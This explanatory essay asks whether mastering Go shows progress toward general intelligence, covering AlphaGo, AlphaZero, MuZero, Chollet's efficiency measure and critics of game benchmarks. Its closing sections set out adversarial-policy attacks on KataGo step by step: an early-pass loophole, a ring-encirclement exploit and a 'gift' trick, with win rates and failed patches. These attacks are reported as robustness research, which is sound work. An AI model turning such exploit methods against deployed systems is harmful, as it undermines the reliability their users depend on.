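# Does mastering a game such as Go show progress toward general intelligence? The argument, and the case for testing planning, world modelling and reflection

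## Go, narrow skill and general intelligence: the background

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, built a series of programs that beat the European champion and then the strongest players in the world. A chess program had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. Some people take such wins as progress toward general intelligence, the ability to become competent at a wide range of tasks, including tasks a system never prepared for. Others think such a win shows only skill at the game itself.

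### The game

A Go board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns putting a stone on one of the 361 intersections. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it, which happens when the stone, or the connected group of the same colour it belongs to, has no empty point left next to it. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other, largely by walling off empty areas. The game ends when both players pass, and they then count their points. White moves second and gets extra points to compensate, usually including a half point to prevent ties.

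A beginner can learn all this in a few minutes, but playing well takes years, partly because there are so many possible positions. Each intersection is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ arrangements, a little over one per cent of them legal. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, puts the number of legal positions at about 10¹⁷⁰, compared with 10⁴⁷ for chess. In 2016 the Dutch computer scientist John Tromp and his team worked out the exact figure, which has 171 digits (American Go E-Journal, *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go*, 2016). A computer checking a billion billion positions every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶.

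If both sides play perfectly, every Go position has a fixed outcome, which a program could in principle find by following every line of play to the end. Researchers have done this for checkers, which has around 10¹⁸ positions, and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Go has far too many lines of play for this method. A game with b legal moves per turn and d turns has roughly b^d lines, and *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives b as about 250 and d as about 150 for Go, which comes to something like 10³⁶⁰ lines. Chess, with about 35 moves per turn and 80 turns, has about 10¹²³, which is also far too many to follow. Chess programs instead looked some moves ahead and scored the positions they reached with rules of thumb, such as who has more pieces. Plaat explains that nobody found rules of thumb that worked well enough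 for Go, and programs in the chess style never got past amateur level.

Several properties of Go matter for everything that follows:

- Both players see the whole position. Poker players do not, since they hide their cards.
- There is no chance in it. Backgammon has dice; in Go, a given move in a given position always leads to the same next position.
- The rules are exact. They settle which moves are legal and when the game is over, with nothing left to judgement.
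- Somebody clearly wins, so a program always gets an unambiguous verdict on how it did.
- Practice is unlimited. Because the rules fit into a short piece of code, a computer can play millions of games with no opponent, no board and no cost beyond the computing.

Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) are bounded games, meaning that they have fixed rules, a finite set of legal moves and a clear result, although chess and shogi occasionally end in a draw. In most of life, goals and rules are less clear. Plaat contrasts Go with preparing a meal or falling in love, where they are often implicit.

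### The programs, and what each one was given

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in New York in May 1997. Its strength came from very fast search and from chess knowledge, almost all of which strong players and programmers had put in by hand. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes programs of this type as using thousands of handcrafted rules meant to cover every eventuality. None of Deep Blue's chess knowledge was useful for another game.

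AlphaGo learned much more of what it used to choose moves. DeepMind began with 30 million positions from games that people had played on an online Go server, and trained a policy network, a neural network that proposes moves, to predict the human's next move. It was right 57% of the time. The network then improved through self-play, playing against earlier versions of itself while training reinforced the moves that tended to lead to wins. The improved network beat the one trained only to imitate people in more than 80% of their games. Finally, DeepMind trained a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. During play, AlphaGo combined these networks with a tree search, which explores possible continuations and compares the resulting positions.

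Training the value network illustrates why unlimited practice matters. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, it memorised who had won. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. So they generated 30 million new positions by self-play, each from a separate game, and trained the network on those. The two errors were then nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Few real-world tasks would let researchers generate so many new examples.

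In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, when Silver and Hassabis (2016) reported it in *AlphaGo* and named the next opponent, Lee Sedol of South Korea, winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, years earlier than most experts had expected. The program was by then a stronger version of the same design, with larger networks, but its training still started from human games. Its designers had also supplied some handmade descriptions of the board, and small patterns of stones for a fast but rough move picker that the search used to play games out to the end.

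A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 online games it played against top professionals around the start of 2017. In May of that year, it beat Ke Jie, then the world number one, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. Master used a newer learning algorithm, but it was still trained first on human games and still used handmade features.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, dropped both. It began with random play and saw no human games at all. For each move it ran a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network would have picked unaided. Training then pushed the network toward two targets: the move probabilities that the search had arrived at, and the eventual winner. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, write the quantity to be minimised as

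l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result and v the predicted one, π the search's move probabilities and p the network's, and the last term discourages large weights. A better network makes for a better search, which makes for better targets, and the loop goes round again. After three days and 4.9 million games, this program beat the version that had beaten Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger one that ran for 40 days beat Master 89–11.

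To test how much the human games had helped, the same team trained an identical network on human moves alone. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. The self-taught program was also late to learn "ladders", a chain of captures that human players meet in their first lessons.

"No human knowledge" needs some care here, and Silver and colleagues are careful. They list what they did supply:

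- the complete rules, including the legal moves in each position;
- a scoring method that works even on an unfinished board;
- a network whose input has the shape of a 19 by 19 grid;
- the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing, which turns every position into eight.

They write that someone would have to replace these items before the program could learn a different game of the same general kind. They also tuned the search settings for Go.

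AlphaZero was the result of replacing them. DeepMind released a first account in December 2017 and published the final results a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues). One algorithm, with one network design and nearly the same settings, learned all three games from self-play. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program in the Deep Blue tradition, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, but it ran on 5,000 specialised chips, so these times understate the computation involved.

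AlphaZero did not use the symmetry trick, since chess pawns only move forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the remaining supplied knowledge as the rules, the grid-shaped input, the typical number of legal moves (used to decide how much to experiment) and a cap on the length of a game. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that plays chess was never trained on Go. The name "AlphaZero" refers to both the training method and the three players it produced, which are easy to confuse.

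### Skill, transfer and generality

A few words do a lot of work in arguments about these programs, and people use them loosely.

Skill is performance on a given task, however the performer acquired it. Someone who types ninety words a minute has that skill whether it came from a course or from twenty years of email. A narrow system is competent only at the task, or small family of tasks, that people built or trained it for. For example, a car park camera that reads number plates may do this better than any human attendant, but it cannot do other tasks, such as directing a driver to the lifts.

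Transfer is the use of what was learned on one task to do better on a different one. A Spanish speaker can learn much of Italian with little effort because the languages are similar. If knowing Italian doesn't then help them learn to juggle, there is no transfer between those two skills.

General intelligence, as described above, means handling a wide range of tasks, including ones you haven't prepared for. Someone who moves to a foreign city and within a few months has worked out the buses, a new job, the tax form and a leaking tap is showing it. Researchers who need a firm threshold usually add a level of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Plaat's threshold is a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human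 can. The two thresholds differ, but no level of skill at a single game would meet either.

A general method is a training procedure that works on many tasks, even if each system it produces is narrow. Flash cards, for example, work for both Dutch vocabulary and the bones of the hand, but a student who has used them only for the bones won't have learned any Dutch. AlphaZero is general in roughly the same way, since one training procedure produced three players, each of which can play only the game it was trained on.

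### Three questions that get run together

"Was AlphaGo a step toward general intelligence?" sounds like one question. It usually contains three.

One question is whether a particular finished program is intelligent. The answer depends heavily on the definition. Plaat observes that AI research mostly asks whether a machine behaves intelligently and leaves aside whether it *is* intelligent. Even judged by behaviour, AlphaGo will seem intelligent to someone who counts superhuman reasoning in a single domain but not to someone who requires range, even if they agree on every fact about the program.

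Whether the method is general is a separate and more practical question, because people can test it by trying the method on something else. AlphaZero was one such test, with three games. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden, but note that very similar algorithms had worked in video games, robotics and industrial control. A method can therefore be more or less general, and it helps to specify the range of tasks each time.

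A third question is whether the success brings general intelligence nearer. The answer is partly a forecast, because it depends on where research is heading. It can also differ from the answers to the other two questions. Even a completely narrow program might contain a component that later proves widely important, or might draw money and talent into the field. A method that works for every board game might still be no help on tasks without rules or a score.

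DeepMind's own announcements moved between the second and third questions. In January 2016, Silver and Hassabis called their methods "general purpose" and hoped to extend them one day to climate modelling and the analysis of disease. In the 2018 announcement, Silver and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems that were very skilled at a specific task often failed when it changed even slightly, and presented AlphaZero's mastery of three games as an important step toward overcoming this. Someone can accept their description of what systems could do at the time and still doubt their judgement about the direction of progress.

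Another approach is to judge progress by three abilities instead of game results: planning, world modelling and reflection. A system plans when it works out the consequences of several possible sequences of actions before choosing what to do. It models the world when it forms an internal representation of its environment, called a world model, and uses it to predict how the environment will change, including in response to its own actions. It reflects when it represents and assesses its own knowledge, reasoning or behaviour and uses that assessment to change what it does.

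## The argument that mastering a bounded game says little about general intelligence

If winning at Go were already a good measure of general intelligence, nobody would need to look at planning, world modelling and reflection instead. The argument that it is a poor measure is older than the Go programs, and most versions of it come down to this:

1. A bounded game has properties that most real tasks lack, such as exact rules, a clear winner and unlimited free practice.
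2. The program's success depends on those properties.
3. A program can master a task without the general abilities that people use for it.
4. So mastering a bounded game is weak evidence of general ability.

The conclusion is fairly modest. Mastering a bounded game is still weak evidence of general intelligence, and the conclusion applies only to the program that plays the game, not to the research behind it.

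### The chess precedent

The argument owes much of its appeal to what happened with chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, said that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Many people agreed. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces the idea to the long-held view of chess as a summit of the intellect, which made playing it well look like a strong sign of general intelligence. In 1957, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

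Claude Shannon, the mathematician who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, had more practical reasons for liking the game. Its moves and goal were sharply defined, and it was neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. As Ensmenger recounts, Shannon also saw that success would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

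In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify spending expensive computer time on correspondence chess, called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, took up the comparison. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) explains that geneticists study fruit flies because a generation takes two weeks and a bottle holds a thousand of them, not because the flies are important. Chess was also convenient, because researchers could compare a program with people at every level of ability and because chess positions pose many different kinds of intellectual problem.

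By 1989 McCarthy thought this promise had come true only to a small extent. Funders wanted a payoff within two years and found chess frivolous. Computer chess had also become a sport and a small business, which gave people little reason to publish how their programs worked. Since the 1960s the best results had come from chess-specific detail and faster hardware, with few new ideas.

Ensmenger attributes much of this to one algorithm, minimax, which most chess programs used to look ahead. Minimax scores the positions it can reach, then works backward, assuming each side always picks its best move. Shannon expected programs of this kind to be slow and weak, and preferred a program that followed only a few promising lines, as people do. But minimax was easy to write (one version from 1976 fit into 1,024 bytes of memory) and hard to break, and it got stronger with every generation of hardware.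 After a minimax program won the Association for Computing Machinery's championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely dropped the alternatives.

Deep Blue took this approach close to its limit. Its opening book drew on more than 700,000 grandmaster games, and a team of grandmasters helped to tune its scoring formula, which had 8,000 terms (Epstein, 2022, *Playing for More than the Win*). A month after the match, McCarthy's review *AI as Sport* (1997) called the victory the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and a major sporting event. Chollet (2019) writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that researchers learned little, if anything, about human thought from building a chess player, and that neither the machine nor the knowledge of how to build it was any use beyond similar board games.

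This argument can be taken too far. Psychologists have learned a good deal by studying people who play chess. *Skill in Chess* (Simon and Chase, 1973) treated the game as a standard task around which findings about human perception and memory could accumulate, and that work doesn't require a strong machine. Kasparov, writing about AlphaZero, thinks that chess still has a role as a laboratory of cognition. That may be so, but researchers would have to study how the player plays, which they can't learn from the match score.

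The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s on, called this general mistake the first-step fallacy, an idea he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Anyone who calls something the first step toward a goal assumes that the remaining steps exist and lead the same way. Someone climbing a hill gets higher, but has no reason to think they will reach the sky if they keep going.

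Dreyfus also had a reason to expect this kind of progress to stop. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he wrote that intelligence "is not a piecemeal affair". He argued that a program might answer clever questions about toy blocks, but without concepts such as giving, needing and wanting it would not count as even partly intelligent. Those concepts connect with so much of human life that programmers might never spell them out. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of one of Dreyfus's arguments, that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong.

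The fallacy is real, but pointing it out only blocks the inference from early success to continued progress. Early success doesn't show that progress will stop either, because a genuine first step looks the same at the time. Dreyfus went on to doubt that there was any reason to think AI possible, and he needed a separate argument for that.

### Do most tasks lack what Go has?

Go has exact rules, a fully visible board and a clear result, which are rare elsewhere. Epstein adds that real problems often involve quantities that vary continuously, which alone means infinitely many choices. A nurse setting the speed of a drip, for example, has a continuous range to choose from instead of a list of legal moves.

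The premise gets weaker when people state it as games versus the real world, because some games lack some of these properties and some serious work has nearly all of them. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) notes that StarCraft II, a video game of military strategy, hides part of the situation from each player, and that a DeepMind program had beaten top players at it by 2019. Writing a mathematical proof in a formal language, by contrast, is serious work that closely resembles Go. The rules are exact, a computer can check every step and give an unambiguous verdict, and a program can make any number of attempts.

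So the more useful questions about a new problem are whether a computer can simulate it accurately and whether the computer can check if an attempt has succeeded, rather than whether the problem is a game.

### Does the program's success depend on it?

AlphaGo's value network clearly depended on a large supply of data, since it memorised game results until DeepMind generated 30 million new positions for it. Driving data is harder to generate. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million recorded situations were too few for a neural network to learn to drive by plain imitation, and a computer can't produce millions more without a very good simulator.

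Chollet also makes the point more generally with a thought experiment. A program has a big table of situations, each paired with a good response. For each new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and gives the same response. This program has almost no ability to generalise, but with unlimited examples it could beat any video game, because the table would eventually hold a close match for every situation. In 2019 Chollet thought that the neural networks of the time were not so different in kind from this program.

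His real-life example is OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find ways to beat it reliably.

Search also depends on the properties of the game. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes McCarthy's remark that chess programs rely on the "limited effective branching" of the move tree, meaning that only a limited number of continuations are worth following.

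The best evidence on the other side is MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which had no copy of the rules to search with. Epstein explains that it learned a network that predicts where each move leads, then searched through those predictions. It played Go better than AlphaZero, so a program can play well without an exact copy of the rules. But MuZero still got a list of legal moves on each turn, a numerical score at the end of each game, and millions of practice games.

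MuZero's predictions made no allowance for dice, and it played backgammon worse than AlphaZero, which had a perfect dice simulator. Its designers added another network to handle chance, and the new version matched AlphaZero. This suggests that the dependence is real but that people can remove it one property at a time. In this case, a researcher had to notice what was missing and redesign the program, because it did not adapt by itself. All of these programs also had a large amount of practice.

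### Can a program do without the abilities that people use?

Deep Blue is enough to show that a program can master a game without general intelligence. In a 1973 list that Chollet quotes, Newell said chess was known to involve planning, evaluation, redefining the situation, several varieties of learning, and other abilities. The assumption was that a program would need all of them to win. But the list came from studies of people, who can use those general abilities to learn chess and many other things. A team that sets out only to win at chess will take any shortcut available, and chess turned out to have some that worked very well.

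A popular version of this premise rests on a bad reason. After Deep Blue won, many commentators said that it showed no intelligence because it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agrees that Deep Blue was not intelligent but thinks this is a terrible reason, because any real explanation of intelligence will have to build it out of smaller parts that, like single neurons, are not intelligent themselves.

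McDermott questions how anyone knows that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second, since people are unaware of nearly everything their brains do. He cites some evidence that much of a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the board with 10,000 positions they have studied. If that is so, the right one "just occurs to them" and people call it insight, but if a computer did the same thing, people could watch it plod through all 10,000 and would call it blind. He compares people who deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess to someone who denies that planes fly, on the grounds that their wings don't flap.

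McDermott calls Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won.

The premise seems best read as a claim about the range of a system's abilities, not its inner workings. AlphaGo's tree search is a fair example of planning, but it can only plan a game of Go.

### How weak is "weak"?

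Evidence for a claim is strong when it would be much more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Mastery of Go is strong evidence that a person has a general ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing the game, as Chollet says of chess, so anyone who plays it at a high level must have used such an ability, which would have worked on many other things. Mastery is very weak evidence that a program has this ability, because programs without it now routinely master Go.

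Made-up numbers illustrate the size of the difference. Suppose an unknown player has a 10% chance of having broad general ability, or odds of 1 to 9. If the player is a person, suppose that one in a hundred people with the ability would master Go, and one in ten thousand without it. Learning that this person has mastered Go then multiplies the odds by 100, which raises the chance to about 92%. If the player is a program built for Go, suppose that it would succeed 90% of the time with general ability and 50% of the time without. Learning that the program has mastered Go then multiplies the odds by only 1.8, which raises the chance to about 17%.

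The conclusion that mastering a bounded game says little about general intelligence follows almost entirely from the fact that a program can master the game without general ability. The special properties of games explain why this is possible, but they matter more for predicting where the same method will work next.

How much mastering Go shows about general intelligence also depends on how the program learned the game. A system that became a master after reading the rules and playing fifty games, with no preparation specific to Go, would be much stronger evidence.

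### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on that last point. He objects to tests of skill because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like, either by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by adding training data, which self-play provides in bulk.

More computing power also improves play. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the Lee Sedol match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reviews DeepMind's own tests of AlphaGo on different machines. The smallest setup used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, and the largest used 1,920 and 280. More hardware alone raised the program's Elo rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, roughly the distance from amateur to professional.

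If skill is for sale, then a test of intelligence has to take account of what the developers paid. So Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, over some range of tasks. In simplified form:

I = average over tasks of [ w × S × GD / (P + E) ]

He measures GD, P and E against the same yardstick, which is the length of the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard. The terms are:

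- S, skill: how well the learner performs in the end. In the main version this is a fixed threshold that counts as having solved the task.
- w, value: how much that level of skill at that task matters to whoever is doing the measuring.
- P, priors: the share of the solution that the learner already contains before it starts.
- E, experience: the relevant information that practice offers and that the learner doesn't yet have, added up over every step of practice.
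- GD, generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution that is still missing for someone who has the learner's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in practice. If doing well in practice is all it takes, GD is zero.

The full formula also averages over the ways practice might go, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time receives less credit.

Suppose two learners end up equally good at a game whose shortest winning program is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. Practice can supply another 600. The last 200 concern situations that never come up in practice, which the learner must work out alone, so GD is 0.2. Each practice game offers 60 bits that the learner doesn't have. Learner A takes in all 60 and is ready after 10 games, while Learner B takes in only 6 and needs 100.

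Learner C is a different case. Its engineers built in 900 bits, two practice games supply another 80, and 20 are left to work out. With S and w set to 1 for everyone, the scores are:

| Learner | Practice games | P | E | GD | Final skill | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 100 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.03 |
| C | 2 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

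All three would score the same on a test of skill. By this measure, A scores nearly eight times as high as B. The gap is smaller than the tenfold difference in their experience because the denominator also includes their priors, which are equal. B's experience adds up to six times the length of the whole solution because the measure counts information again each time B encounters it without learning it. C scores lowest despite practising least, because its engineers built most of the solution into it.

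Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. For AlphaZero, the learner is DeepMind's training procedure, and the finished network that plays chess is its product. That learner has a huge amount of experience (E). The closely related AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days. Epstein mentions that top young Go students in Japan attend boarding schools devoted to the game and often turn professional by the age of 12. A child who had played ten games a day since birth would have played about 44,000 by then, under 1% as many. Counting games is a crude comparison, since the child also has teachers and years of looking at shapes, but those differences would have to account for a very large gap.

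There are some problems with the definition, and Chollet admits to most of them:

- Nobody can calculate it exactly. He says that it would be impractical to put a full number on a system's prior knowledge, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.
- Someone has to choose the tasks and the values, and the choice is subjective.
- The main formula leaves out computing power, although he notes that one could add it. For AlphaGo that is a big omission.

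Efficiency also may not be what people care about. A hospital wants a surgeon who operates well and doesn't much mind how long the training took. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. But a system trained at enormous expense on nearly everything people do could score very badly on efficiency and still be able to do most jobs. Its score would be a warning about how it might handle something really new, but a poor guide to how useful or dangerous it was.

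McCarthy proposed a version of this idea for computer chess decades earlier. In his tournaments, judges would pick critical positions and programs would compete to find the answer after looking at the fewest possibilities.

### The method was more general than the player

The obvious objection to this argument is AlphaZero, which uses one method for three games. Lyre classes Deep Blue as narrow and AlphaZero as "potentially generalizable". Lyre sees DeepMind's results as remarkable steps toward general AI, but still a long way from it, because somebody has to specify the system's target.

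Brundage answered this before AlphaZero existed. He thought the methods behind AlphaGo were fairly general, because they had already succeeded on many different problems. But he wrote that they had so far shown progress in "general approaches for building narrow systems". That doesn't entail much progress toward general systems, which would need, among other things, transfer from one task to another.

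He also thought people should give AlphaGo's result less weight because of the effort behind it. A team of 15 to 20 people built the program, some of them experts in computer Go, and their knowledge of the game shaped the design. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had taken the program it already had for Atari video games, applied it to Go and got the same result. He said everyone should think more highly of the methods if self-play alone produced comparable performance, or if the same kinds of network reached superhuman play at other games.

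By the end of 2017 DeepMind had done both, so by Brundage's criteria its methods were more general than AlphaGo had shown. The other half of his distinction still holds, because none of the three AlphaZero players benefits from what the other two learned.

If intelligence is defined as learning efficiency, it lies in the learner rather than the finished player, so the training procedure is the thing to judge. The procedure handled three games, which counts in its favour and gives it a wider range than Deep Blue. But that range is still tiny, because all three are similar board games, and the procedure used a vast amount of practice.

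### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, challenge general intelligence as a standard by arguing that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. They say evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

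Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He is certainly good at chess compared with other people, but not compared with a computer, and it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does. They argue that Carlsen shows the limit of how far humans can adapt to chess, and that this limit is low.

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

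That reply is correct, and Chollet had already said much the same. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, and they can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they cannot function on the surface of Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, a description that Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms.

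Even if people aren't general either, AlphaGo can still be faulted for being narrow, because the argument about games doesn't depend on an absolute standard of generality. It depends only on some systems being able to become competent at many more tasks than others. Carlsen, for example, can drive, cook and learn Portuguese if he wants to. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace general intelligence with "adaptability", meaning how quickly a system learns new tasks and how many it can learn. A program that plays only Go does just as badly by that measure.

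The Carlsen example even supports the view that mastering a game is weak evidence of general intelligence. If superhuman chess is computationally easy, a program can manage it without general ability.

### Moving the goalposts

The last objection is that the argument is unfair. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. People call this the AI effect. Chollet quotes her, along with Reed's remark that something stops counting as intelligent once people know how a machine does it. If critics would dismiss any success as soon as it happened, they aren't really making a claim about machines.

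People who object that the standard for intelligence has moved have a point. In 1958 leading researchers considered chess central to the human intellect, but by the time a machine became champion, hardly anyone in the field still did, a change Shannon had predicted.

Chollet replies that the old standard was mistaken because a machine can play chess well without being able to learn. The two abilities go together in people, so it is natural to treat one as proof of the other. The intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers, who used it to produce a chess program. On this view, no single skill is enough to show general intelligence, and a real test would have to examine how a system picks up many skills that nobody prepared it for.

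This is a good reason to change a test. If people can pass an eye exam by memorising the chart, the optician should get a new chart, and nobody would call that moving the goalposts. But a critic with no good reason can say the same thing. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the objection came before or after the result. The people who objected in May 1997 that Deep Blue's search was "blind" were making up a rule after the match. McDermott, who had told his students a year earlier that computers were many years away from challenging the best players, at least said openly that he had been wrong. Brundage published his distinction between general methods and general systems before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. In 1989, McCarthy expected a program to beat the world chess champion within ten years, mostly through known techniques and faster hardware, and in the same paper he explained why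 computer chess had done so little for AI.

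## How far game skill carries over when the game changes

The argument that a win at Go shows little progress toward general intelligence depends on game programs having a narrow range. People can measure that range by changing what a program faces and seeing how much of its skill remains. The smallest change is an opponent with an unfamiliar style. Larger changes, in increasing order, are different rules or a different-looking screen, new games of a similar kind, and tasks unrelated to the original game.

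For an altered game, the useful number is the share of the original score that remains, next to the same share for people, since some changes make a game harder for everyone. For a new game or task, the measure is

transfer = (score on the new task after learning the old one) − (score on the new task without the old one)

with equal practice on the new task in both cases. Say a pianist and a complete beginner each take ten organ lessons. If the pianist then scores 70 in an organ exam and the beginner 30, knowing the piano was worth 40 points. If both score 30, it was worth nothing, however well the pianist plays the piano.

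### A new opponent

A new opponent should be easy for a Go program to handle, because the rules, board and goal stay the same. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, against a new opponent. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Its search runs for a set number of "visits" per move, each adding roughly one position to those it has examined.

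The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned from its own moves in those games, and when looking ahead it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. This was close to a loophole, because under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with, a few stray enemy stones were enough to cancel a large territory. After its last move, KataGo predicted, on average, that it would win by about 134 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, then trained a new adversary against the repaired program.

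The new adversary found a much more interesting weakness, which works like this on the board:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks dead, meaning that it can't avoid capture.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere.
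5. The adversary fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which decides the game.

In one game the team analysed, the small group appeared from move 20 and the encirclement began on move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In these games KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before the capture.

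The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made a mistake with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

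This adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without computer help, winning 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that a professional would almost never lose with. The adversary also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

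### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a patched version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against patched versions, and its win rate at 4,096 visits climbed back to 47% with a slightly different ring attack.

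Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this patch and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and training an adversary to beat the latest KataGo. For the other, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suggested that it might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

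They then trained fresh attackers against each defence:

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo December 2023, patched | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo December 2023, patched | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, patched | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
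| KataGo May 2024, patched | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Even the lowest setting here, 512 visits, is eight times what Tseng and colleagues think KataGo needs for superhuman play. In the "gift", a different trick, KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and then can't recapture because a rule forbids recreating an earlier position. KataGo had trained with that rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves it forbids.

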